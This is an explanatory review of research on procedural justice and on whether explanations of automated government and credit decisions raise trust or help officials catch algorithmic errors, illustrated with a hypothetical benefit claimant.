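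Excuses also worked better than justifications. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, define an excuse as admitting that something bad happened while denying responsibility for it. A justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was so bad. Petrie's council would be giving an excuse if it wrote that national rules left it no choice, and a justification if it wrote that refusing high-risk claims protects money for people in need. Shaw and colleagues had predicted the difference from fairness theory, in which people assign blame by comparing what happened with what the authority could and should have done. A good excuse convinces people that the authority could not have acted differently.

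This finding is uncomfortable for institutions that use software, because they can offer "the system flagged your claim" as an excuse. The excuse would be misleading, since the council bought the system and chose 70 as the cut-off, but it might still make Petrie less angry. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that explanations work when the recipient finds them adequate and sincere, which does not make them true. Most of the studies they review concern employers, so evidence on how far the effect extends to a benefit letter has to come from experiments on automated decisions and placebo explanations.

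### Does fair treatment cause acceptance?

Most evidence from outside the laboratory is correlational, and satisfied people may simply rate everything more highly. The political scientist James Gibson raised a version of this problem in 1989 using an American survey. Perceived fairness correlated with legitimacy at 0.42, and legitimacy with acceptance of decisions at 0.15, but the direct link between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05. Gibson concluded that people who already regard an authority as legitimate see its procedures as fair. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that fairness could increase acceptance by increasing legitimacy, which would produce a link of about 0.42 × 0.15, or 0.06. The figures fit both accounts, and MacCoun thinks that causation almost surely runs in both directions.

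The dispute has mattered most in policing, where reformers have promised that people will obey the law more if officers treat them respectfully. Tyler interviewed people in Chicago twice and found that their first ratings of the police and courts predicted later compliance better than early compliance predicted later ratings. This is some evidence that the ratings affect compliance, but an unmeasured difference between people could also produce the pattern. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that researchers had not shown that police can increase compliance by treating people more fairly.

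In a 2022 randomised trial, David Weisburd and colleagues assigned 120 crime hot spots in three American cities to officers with or without intensive training in procedural justice. The trained officers treated people more respectfully and made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, and recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the comparison areas. Residents were also less likely to think that the police harassed people. The trial is good evidence that training changes what officers do, but weaker evidence for Tyler's claim that fair treatment increases compliance by increasing legitimacy, because residents' ratings of police legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

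### The process as a cue

Lind and Kees van den Bos combined much of this work in fairness heuristic theory. People who submit to an authority risk exploitation and usually cannot tell in advance whether it deserves trust, so they use whatever evidence of fairness they have as a shortcut. If they can assess only the process or only the outcome, they rely on the one they can assess.

Experiments have largely supported the theory's predictions about when the process should matter less. Being allowed to speak had less effect on people who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, who knew what others had received, or who learned the result before the procedure. MacCoun cautions that nearly all direct tests took place in laboratories and that nobody knows how often those conditions occur elsewhere.

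Petrie learns the result in the first line of her benefit refusal letter, which should weaken the effect of whatever follows. But she does not know how the council treated other people with irregular deposits, and she has no independent way to judge its honesty, so she has to rely mostly on the letter's tone and reasons.

Direct knowledge of what the outcome should be can outweigh the apparent fairness of the process. Linda Skitka and David Houston found that due process affected people's views of a verdict when the case was ambiguous. When participants had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair even if the trial had been conducted properly. Petrie, who knows where the deposits came from, is in a similar position.

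A fair-seeming process, like an acceptable explanation, is evidence of a good decision only if good decision-makers produce it more often than bad ones. Suppose half of all refusals come from careful councils, which get 5 per cent of them wrong, and half from careless ones, which get 25 per cent wrong. If both kinds send courteous letters with 90 per cent of their refusals, a refusal with a courteous letter has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, the same as refusals overall. Now suppose careful councils phone the applicant before 80 per cent of their refusals, and careless councils before 20 per cent. A refusal then has a 9 per cent chance of being wrong if the applicant got a call, and a 21 per cent chance if she did not. These figures exclude any mistakes that the calls caught before a refusal was issued.

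Courtesy is a poor sign of a careful decision because a careless council can easily be polite. An invitation to comment after a final decision is not much better, though it made the students in the 1990 study feel fairly treated. The useful signs are hard to produce without doing some of the work of deciding well, such as asking about the deposits before refusing or replying to the applicant's particular point.

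### The charge of false consciousness

Critics of this research worry that authorities will prefer signs of fairness that take little effort to provide. The psychologist Dennis Fox made this charge in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice* (1999), which borrows the Marxist term for false beliefs that work against the interests of those who hold them. Fox argued that procedures can look fair without being fair, and that a technically fair procedure can still have a predetermined result. He thought researchers make this worse when they move from finding that people care about procedure to suggesting that procedure is what they should care about. An authority can then answer a complaint about the result by drawing attention to the method.

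MacCoun took seriously the charge that a process that seems fair can be used to placate people. A collaborator watched a judge and several lawyers agree a settlement without the clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer feared that she would reject it without a hearing, so the judge dressed as if for a trial, seated her in the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom and listened to her account. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims. The sociologist Erving Goffman had described the general practice in 1952. Con artists called it "cooling the mark out", which meant helping the victim to accept the loss and go home quietly.

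People who feel well treated by a benefit office may stop challenging its errors, which is a danger. Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 workers who had lost their jobs, and found that how workers were treated during the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they would file a legal claim than how much money they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could save $13,200 per dismissal by making sure that staff saw their treatment as honest and respectful. Some of those savings would come from avoiding pointless lawsuits, but some would presumably come from workers with good claims deciding not to sue.

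Defenders reply that fair treatment is worth having for its own sake. The New Jersey litigants wanted a hearing more than they wanted to win, and it would be odd to call them deceived when they got one. That is a good reason for Petrie's council to listen to her, but not a reason for her to believe the council has read her bank statements correctly. The defense also does not apply to the plaintiff in the empty courtroom, who may have thought the judge was still deciding her case.

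Fair procedures may also produce better decisions. The experiment on prejudice supports this, and so does common sense when the applicant, like Petrie, has the missing fact. The benefit depends on someone hearing her before the decision and being able to act on what she says. The students in the 1990 experiment who spoke after the decision still got the heavier workload.

Empty consultation can backfire on institutions that use it, but there is evidence that this is not the usual result. In experiments from the late 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues found what they called a frustration effect. People who had their say and still got a poor result could become more resentful than people who had never spoken, particularly when they learned that others also thought the result unfair. In the 1990 experiment, however, comments raised fairness ratings even though the experimenter had announced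 openly that they would change nothing. Fox, citing work by Ronald Cohen, adds that employees often recognise sham participation because they know that managers have interests of their own, whereas people in court rarely do because courts present their decision-makers as neutral.

MacCoun suggested treating false consciousness as a measurable error. Researchers can compare citizens' beliefs about a procedure with how much it affects results, and their beliefs about outcomes with the actual outcomes. For Petrie's council, that would mean checking whether applicants who rate their treatment as fair are less likely to have received a wrong refusal.

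## Do explanations raise citizens' trust in automated government decisions?

In most experiments, explanations raise people's ratings of automated government decisions, especially when they refer to the applicant's own case. Researchers usually study this with vignettes, short invented stories whose wording they vary at random. A participant reads that an authority has turned someone down, sees one version of the explanation, and rates the decision or the decision-maker.

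*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested two kinds of transparency that people often treat as one. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can inspect it, and explainable if someone can give the person affected a reason for the result. The experiment used two scenarios, a denied visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explainability had a larger effect on trust than accessibility, though the effects were not consistent across the scenarios. Trust rose in the human decision-maker as well as the software, so an official may get credit for an explanation that a program produced. When *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China, explanations again raised trust, but so did accessibility.

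People also become slightly more favourable to a system after a general explanation of it. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) asked representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, in fields that included health, public services and online shopping. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the system decide. Most of the increase came through warmer attitudes to the systems, and less came through changes in beliefs about them. This is roughly what one would expect if the explanations made the systems more likeable without telling people much about how well they worked.

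### Five versions of a refusal

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared types of letter in more detail. They recruited 4,250 people to match the German population by age, gender and education, and showed each three refusals. An asylum seeker could not move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother did not get a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a graduate did not get onto a master's course in psychology. About half the participants saw letters signed by an official called Meyer, and the others read that a machine had decided without human involvement.

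Each participant saw one of five types of letter. In the most basic version of the mother's letter, the authority tells her that it cannot offer a place. The placebo version adds that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations. The abstract-rule version instead gives the criterion, which is the capacity of the centres she selected. The causal and counterfactual versions state the criterion and also apply it to her. In the causal version, the authority explains that the centres she named have no free places. In the counterfactual version, it explains that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

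Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. Refusals without reasons scored about 3.2 when an official had decided and 2.7 when software had. The table shows how many points each type of letter added.

| Type of letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | +0.39 | +0.30 |
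| Abstract rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Even with a causal explanation, automated refusals were rated only about 3.9 on average, just under the midpoint of the scale. But individual reasons raised ratings more for software than for officials, cutting the advantage of human decisions from more than half a point to about 0.2. The difference between the causal and counterfactual letters was not statistically significant overall.

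These ratings measure fairness, which is related to trust but not the same, and the participants were reading letters addressed to strangers. The ratings also seem to reflect one general impression, since the two fairness ratings correlated at 0.88 and participants who thought a decision fair tended to find it comprehensible too.

### The photocopier study

The idea that an empty reason might work as well as a real one comes from a psychology experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). At a university photocopier in New York, experimenters asked people who were about to use it whether they could go first with five pages. With no reason given, 60 per cent agreed. When the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, 94 per cent agreed. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier,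 93 per cent agreed. Langer and colleagues argued that people often follow a familiar script, agreeing to a small favour when given a reason without paying attention to the reason itself.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the other half of the experiment, in which the experimenter had twenty pages. In that half, 24 per cent of people agreed when given no reason, 24 per cent when given the empty reason, and 42 per cent when given the real one. The empty reason raised agreement only when the request was small. The groups were also small, with about 15 people in each of the five-page groups, so the jump from 60 to 93 per cent was a difference of about five people.

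The paper had 1,514 citations by 2024, according to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The post found uncritical mentions of the paper in applied journals, but also a partial replication. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reported four studies, three of them at copying machines, in which people's willingness to give way depended on the kind of reason they heard, which suggests they were listening to it. *Decisions Made on Autopilot?* (2018), from the Colorado Division of Probation Services, cautions that the original study doesn't show how people respond to requests from someone in authority, which matters for government letters.

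Losing housing benefit is far more serious than waiting for someone to copy twenty pages, so if Langer and colleagues were right, Petrie should read her refusal closely enough to notice if the reason given explains nothing.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one, and concluded that placebos may produce levels of trust similar to those from real explanations. But with about ten people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, of well over one standard deviation, so real explanations could have raised trust considerably more than placebos without the researchers noticing.

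Henning and Langenbach had more than 400 people in each group, and their placebo raised fairness ratings overall. It made no significant difference when an official had refused to let the asylum seeker move. In the university case, the placebo raised ratings by 0.51 points and the abstract rule raised them by 0.17, so readers thought the empty letter was fairer than the informative one.

Henning and Langenbach suggest that the university rule may have been too long. The wording of the abstract-rule letter may also explain why it scored worse than the placebo. The letter gave the grade limit for the course as 2.10, and participants had just read that the applicant's grade was 1.90. Since 1 is the top grade in Germany, her grade was better than the limit. The requirement she had failed was about the content of her degree, and the letter mentioned it only vaguely. Some readers may have concluded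 that the university had made a mistake, whereas the placebo gave them nothing to compare with her file. If so, the more informative letter scored worse because it gave readers a way to doubt the decision, which a good explanation should sometimes do.

The German participants had nothing at stake, and the photocopier results suggest that empty reasons work best in that situation. The participants' ratings may therefore overstate the effect a placebo explanation would have on a real applicant.

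### The reason or the effort of giving one

The best evidence that people respond to the act of explaining comes from research on a Dutch police tool that advises people whether to file a report of online trade fraud, such as a fake web shop. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two representative survey experiments with a mock version of the tool. The first, with 717 people, compared an account of how the system works, a reason for the particular recommendation, and a combination of the two. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The other, with 1,005 people, tested whether it helped to add instructions for getting the result the person wanted. An earlier summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), called the effect of those instructions "limited but real". The researchers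 suggested that people may trust the advice more because they see the government making an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains.

ALGOPOL's *Increasing trust in the police* (2021), a news item from the research project behind these experiments, attributes more of the effect to an explanation's content. It describes the effect of a specific reason as substantial and the effect of an account of the procedure as small. The German figures also suggest that the act of explaining has some effect, but that a reason about the applicant's own case has more. The placebo produced about a quarter of the gain that a causal explanation did when software had decided, and nearly half when an official had decided.

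People who prefer specific reasons may still be persuaded by false ones. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who ran the Dutch study, rewrote the messages in which the police tool advises people not to file a report, so that each gave a reason. According to ALGOPOL, 72 per cent of the people who had received the old messages filed a report anyway, while in the experiment only 9.4 per cent of those who saw a reason did so. The figures are hard to compare, because the first group were real users who thought someone had cheated them and the second were survey participants using a mock system. If the new messages do have a large effect in practice, the benefit depends on the reasons being true. One reason is that the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy. When the list is right, the police receive fewer pointless reports. But when a listed shop has started cheating its customers, some victims will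 be persuaded not to report it, and the police will lose the reports that would have shown them the list was out of date.

The refusal letter Kémy Adé received from the Canadian immigration department was specific but false, and anyone who had not seen her file could have found it convincing.

### One letter at a time

Experiments can also exaggerate the effect of an explanation by letting people compare several. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, all ending badly for the person concerned. Each case came with either no explanation or one of four kinds: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation for each input, a similar past case, or statistics about people of the same age, gender or income.

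Nineteen people first talked through the cases in a laboratory. They were often willing to accept a refusal if it was explained by something the person affected could reasonably have done differently, but they objected when it was based on something like gender or place of birth. Several, including the participant whose complaint gave the paper its title, disliked any use of statistics about other people. Almost all of the participants thought the decisions about overbooked flights were very unfair, so the researchers left those cases out of the later studies.

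Binns and colleagues then ran two studies online. In one, 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, and differences between the cases obscured any effect of the explanations. In the other, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each with a different kind of explanation, and their ratings differed by kind of explanation. Petrie will get one letter from one council, so the first study is closer to her situation. But it had only 65 people in each group, so it could have missed effects of the size that Henning and Langenbach found with six times as many.

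Other researchers have varied how much participants learn about an automated loan decision. The amount of information affected how fair the explanation seemed, and people who thought it was fairer tended to rate the system as more trustworthy. How much participants thought they knew about AI also made a difference.

The correlation of about 0.2 that Atf and Lewis found across the wider literature is a poor guide to any particular letter because it averages over very different systems and readers. Individual reasons raised ratings of automated refusals in Germany by more than a point, whereas *'Just like I thought'* reports that explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in a mock predictive policing system. Atf and Lewis also focused mainly on AI that does not generate text, so their figure is weak evidence about letters drafted by a language model. And where a study measures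 explainability and trust with the same questionnaire, people who like a system may rate it highly on both.

### Experiments in which the decision could be wrong

In the experiments on citizens described so far, researchers varied the explanation but not the soundness of the decision. Henning and Langenbach's participants could not know whether the daycare centres were really full. If a clerk had entered the number of places wrongly, the mother would have received the same causal letter, and participants would have given it the same ratings. The 1.22 points therefore measure how persuasive the reason was. Binns and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveyed the model's logic, though they agreed that faithfulness matters if explanations are to be more than comforting stories.

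To test whether added trust is warranted, researchers also have to vary whether the decision is correct, much as Jacovi and Miller proposed. A few experiments come closer to doing this, but none involves a benefit office.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) describes an online experiment in which 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose results are hard to check. People who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than people who saw only its predictions. Since the system was unreliable for everyone, the extra trust was misplaced. Many government decisions are just as hard for outsiders to check.

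Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in "Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system", tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system with retired police officers and members of the public. The combined version increased the retired officers' feeling of trust without improving their decisions, and none of the three helped people trust the system appropriately.

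The largest of these experiments comes from Britain's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine applying for a credit card. Each saw one accepted application and four refusals, and had to accept or challenge the lender's decision after reading an explanation. Only one of the four refusals was correct. In another, the lender had recorded a debt collection that never happened. In the other two, the algorithm had erred by giving too much weight to a single item or ignoring a relevant one, such as an income of £280,000.

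One group saw a list of the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. Another saw the items the algorithm had used, how much each mattered, and the exact rule that produced the decision. The table shows how many people in these two groups accepted each refusal.

| Refusal | List of data | Important items and exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94% | 93% |
| Wrong, false record | 8% | 7% |
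| Wrong, relied too much on one item | 23% | 41% |
| Wrong, ignored a relevant item | 49% | 69% |

People who saw the list accepted 94 per cent of the correct refusals and, on average, 27 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 67 points. For people who saw the rule, the gap was 54 points, so the fuller explanation made them worse at telling correct refusals from wrong ones. Yet 76 per cent of them were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72 per cent of those who saw the list, and 78 per cent thought they had been given enough information, compared with 62 per cent.

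Belton and colleagues suspect that the rule led people to check whether the lender had followed it, and distracted them from asking whether it was sensible. They did not design the experiment to test this, so they present it as a hypothesis. The hypothesis would apply to the general-rule version of Petrie's letter. She can confirm that 74 is above the cut-off, and the refusal may then seem to be in order.

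The experiment has limits as evidence about government. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment compares fuller explanations with a plain one and cannot show whether the plain one helped. Belton and colleagues also judged which refusals were wrong using their own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment, so siding with the algorithm in the last two cases was not obviously unreasonable. In the case with the false record, participants could compare the lender's data with the applicant's profile, and more than nine in ten challenged the refusal whichever explanation they saw. Participants were also warned that the algorithm could make mistakes, and a benefit office is unlikely to put that warning in a refusal letter.

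## Do explanations help officials catch a system's mistakes?

The caseworker who reviews Petrie's file can prevent a wrong refusal more easily than Petrie can, because she sees the score of 74 before the council has sent anything. Governments that defend AI-assisted decisions usually count on people like her to catch the software's mistakes. An explanation might help by pointing her to five cash deposits she can ask about. It might also make the score look well founded, so she signs without asking. In most experiments, people who see explanations agree with the software more often, whether or not it is right, and become no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

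### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers usually ask participants to decide a case alone, then give a final answer after seeing the system's advice, with or without an explanation. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It comes from older psychological research on advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then makes the final decision.

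The first judgement matters because agreement is ambiguous. If the caseworker already thinks Petrie has misreported her income, and the software thinks so too, her refusal reveals nothing about the software's influence. Cases in which the two disagree are more informative. On a yes-or-no question one side must then be right, and researchers calculate a rate for each possibility:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started with the wrong answer switched to correct advice.
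- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice.

An ideal reviewer would score 100 per cent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A reviewer who always follows the software would score 100 per cent on relative AI reliance but zero on relative self-reliance.

Many researchers use simpler measures based only on final answers. One is error detection, the difference between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. It is zero for someone who accepts all advice and for someone who decides by coin toss. People also make mistakes of their own, and some will match the software's, so a wrong final answer doesn't always show that someone followed the advice. Unless researchers record people's judgements before showing them the advice, they need a comparison group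 that never sees it.

### How accuracy can rise while error detection falls

Suppose software advises a council's caseworkers on whether claims are honest, and the council then adds explanations to the advice. The caseworkers now follow correct advice 85 per cent of the time instead of 75, and wrong advice 70 per cent of the time instead of 50.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
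| Follow correct advice | 75% | 85% |
| Follow wrong advice | 50% | 70% |
| Error detection | 25 points | 15 points |
| Accuracy if the system is right 80% of the time | 70% | 74% |
| Accuracy if the system is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 57.5% |

On a yes-or-no question, a caseworker gets the right answer by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, and explanations raise the share of correct advice she follows from 75 to 85 per cent but lower the share of wrong advice she rejects from 50 to 30 per cent, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70 without explanations and 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.74 with them.

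Out of 1,000 claims, the software gives wrong advice on 200. Caseworkers catch 100 of those mistakes without explanations but only 60 with them. If Petrie's claim is among the 200, explanations reduce the chance that a caseworker will correct the mistake from 50 to 30 per cent. The total number of wrong decisions still falls from 300 to 260, because caseworkers reject correct advice on 80 fewer claims. A council that measured only accuracy would therefore conclude that the explanations had worked.

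Whether explanations make officials' decisions more accurate depends on how often the system is right. If explanations make officials 10 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice and 20 points more likely to follow wrong advice, and the system is right in a share p of cases, accuracy changes by 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20 points. Explanations then improve decisions when the system is right more than two thirds of the time and worsen them when it is right less often. For other figures, the break-even share is the rise in following wrong advice divided by the sum of the two rises.

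The relevant p is how often the advice is right in the cases that officials review, which may be far below the system's overall accuracy. Suppose the council's software is right about 950 of 1,000 applications, or 95 per cent. It flags 80 as misreported, 40 of them wrongly, and misses ten that are misreported. If caseworkers review only the flagged claims, the advice they see is right half the time, and the explanations would lower accuracy by five points.

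### From early doubts to pooled results

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a 2021 paper by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cast doubt on the expectation that explanations help people catch errors. In its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. Some could see the model's inner workings, and others saw only its estimate. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

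In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Earlier experiments had often used systems much more accurate than the participants, so anything that increased agreement with the system would also have increased accuracy. Bansal and colleagues chose a system about as accurate as people. Participants working with it outperformed people alone and the system alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

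Haag has since pooled results from 27 articles on yes-or-no tasks. People who saw explained advice did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw unexplained advice (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). That is roughly one percentage point of accuracy if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points, as they did in one recent experiment. People who received explained advice did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who worked without help, but that difference mostly reflects the benefit of the advice itself.

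Even that effect may be overstated. Haag rated each study for risk of bias from flaws such as unclear random assignment or dropping many participants from the analysis. The effect was 0.28 in studies with high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations.

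By contrast, Atf and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The two reviews cover different experiments, but the comparison suggests that explanations affect how much people trust a system considerably more than how well they decide.

Haag's analysis measures accuracy, so the small average gain could come from people agreeing more often with systems that were mostly right, a limitation that the worked example makes important. Haag could not test whether the effect depended on the system's accuracy, because too few studies reported the necessary figures or varied that accuracy enough.

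### Recent experiments that separate right advice from wrong

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, reported what happened when the advice was wrong. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which meant naming what the student did and crediting effort rather than talent. GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers selected the items so that its advice was right for 80 per cent of them.

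On the items where the AI was wrong, the tutors gave the same wrong answer as the AI 52 per cent of the time without advice, 66 per cent when they saw its verdict, and 75 per cent when they also saw written reasons. Much of the apparent overreliance could therefore be coincidence, since people found these items hard anyway. Written reasons also made participants less likely to reject correct advice. Neither reasons nor highlighted passages significantly improved accuracy, and both added several seconds to each judgement. The researchers made the AI's first five suggestions correct so that participants would not lose confidence in it, which probably encouraged agreement.

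A newer experiment with a different task reached a similar result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the prices in 16 online listings were reasonable. An AI system had judged each car from its photographs, from its written specifications, and from both together. It was correct on three quarters of the listings. All participants saw the combined verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, some the separate verdicts, and some both.

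Mishra and colleagues call a correct final decision "appropriate reliance", because on a yes-or-no task people can be right only by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. The rate of appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 per cent with the combined verdict alone to 63.9 per cent with an explanation, and to 66.9 per cent with the explanation and the separate verdicts. The gain came mainly from participants agreeing with the advice more often. Those who saw everything followed correct advice 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for those who saw only the combined verdict. But they rejected wrong advice only 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for those who saw only the combined verdict.

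| Experiment and participants | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, tutors, verdict only | 79% | 66% | 13 points |
| Tutors, verdict with written reasons | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Crowd workers, verdict only | 87% | 76% | 11 points |
| Crowd workers, verdict with written reasons | 89% | 80% | 9 points |
| Mishra and colleagues, verdict only | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
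| Verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

The tutors' figures resemble the invented ones. Written reasons made the tutors about five points more likely to follow correct advice and nine points more likely to follow wrong advice. At those rates, the reasons would have made their decisions worse if the AI had been right less than 64 per cent of the time. In the used-car study, explanations raised agreement but did not measurably change how often participants rejected wrong advice.

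Agreement between a system's verdicts can easily mislead an official. In the used-car study, Mishra and colleagues arranged the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its photograph and specification verdicts agreed or conflicted, which meant that agreement carried no information. Participants who could see that the verdicts agreed nevertheless followed correct advice more often (80 per cent against 70.8) and rejected wrong advice less often (25 per cent against 37.5). Seeing that the verdicts conflicted did not change their behaviour. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions. Similarly, if an explanation lists cash deposits, changes of address and a second employer, Petrie's caseworker could mistake them for three separate findings against her, although one model weighed them all.

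Giving people more ways to question a system can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people each judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. Other groups could also look through five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, request them from a menu-driven chatbot, or put questions in their own words to an assistant built on GPT-4.

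Final decisions matched the advice 74 per cent of the time in the group without explanations and 85 to 89 per cent in the others. Relative self-reliance, the rate at which people kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong, averaged 57 per cent without explanations, 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the GPT-4 assistant. Each person saw at most three pieces of wrong advice, so the individual rates are rough, but the drop is large and statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

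People who used the GPT-4 assistant spent an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only the advice, so they are unlikely to have accepted the recommendations without scrutiny. Yet they were worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which facts had influenced the model. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. This is a concern for agencies that plan to give caseworkers a chat assistant to answer questions about a score, because a fluent answer can be persuasive even when the score is wrong.

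People may also hand over responsibility to a system they think they understand. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 crowd workers whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. The workers got advice from a model that was 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers corrupted some of its inputs until it was right only half the time. Participants who found the system more transparent tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome. Those who held either belief more strongly tended to abandon right answers for wrong advice more often. When the researchers controlled for both beliefs, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer of these mistakes.

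These are statistical links between questionnaire answers and behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups. Seeing explanations was only weakly correlated with switching to wrong advice (0.105). The link with responsibility is still worth taking seriously in a benefit office, because a caseworker who reads a detailed breakdown of a score may feel that somebody has already done the investigating.

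### Experiments with civil servants and police

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on whether officials defer to software more than they would to a person. They were looking for automation bias, which they defined as relying too heavily on an algorithm's advice despite warning signals from other sources. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and the researchers found the same when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants.

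This is some reassurance that officials do not treat software as infallible. It does not show that they catch its mistakes, since people can follow an algorithm and an expert equally often and be wrong to follow either.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Members of the public showed it with advice from either source, but the civil servants did not. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch families were wrongly pursued over childcare benefits, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the civil servants' result may not hold at other times or in other countries.

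None of the three experiments varied explanations, so they don't show how an explanation would interact with a stereotype. Petrie's attribution letter lists frequent moves, cash payments and two low-paid jobs. An official who already distrusts people who live like that could find the list convincing because of that distrust rather than its value as evidence.

In *Will algorithms blind people?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) compared people who made government decisions without software, with advice from rule-based software, or with advice from machine learning. Both kinds of software sometimes gave wrong suggestions. Participants made more correct decisions with software than without it, and explanations combined with experience helped them detect wrong suggestions. Even experienced participants missed some, and Janssen and colleagues concluded that being able to understand and trace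 a decision is not enough to prevent wrong ones.

This is the most encouraging result for explanations in government work. It supports giving explanations to staff who know the cases well, but offers much less support for expecting explanations to make up for inexperience. An agency that brings in software to hire fewer experienced caseworkers would lose the experience that the result depends on, which it cannot buy from a supplier.

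Selten (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms*, describes frontline work as needing individual human judgement that software can inform but not replace. In the experiment with a mock predictive policing system, where explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust, officers tended to trust and follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. That habit protects against software errors that look odd to an experienced officer, but not against mistakes the officer and the software share. It can also lead officers to reject good advice that contradicts their prejudices. Explanations also did not improve the decisions of the retired officers in Mehrotra and colleagues' experiment.

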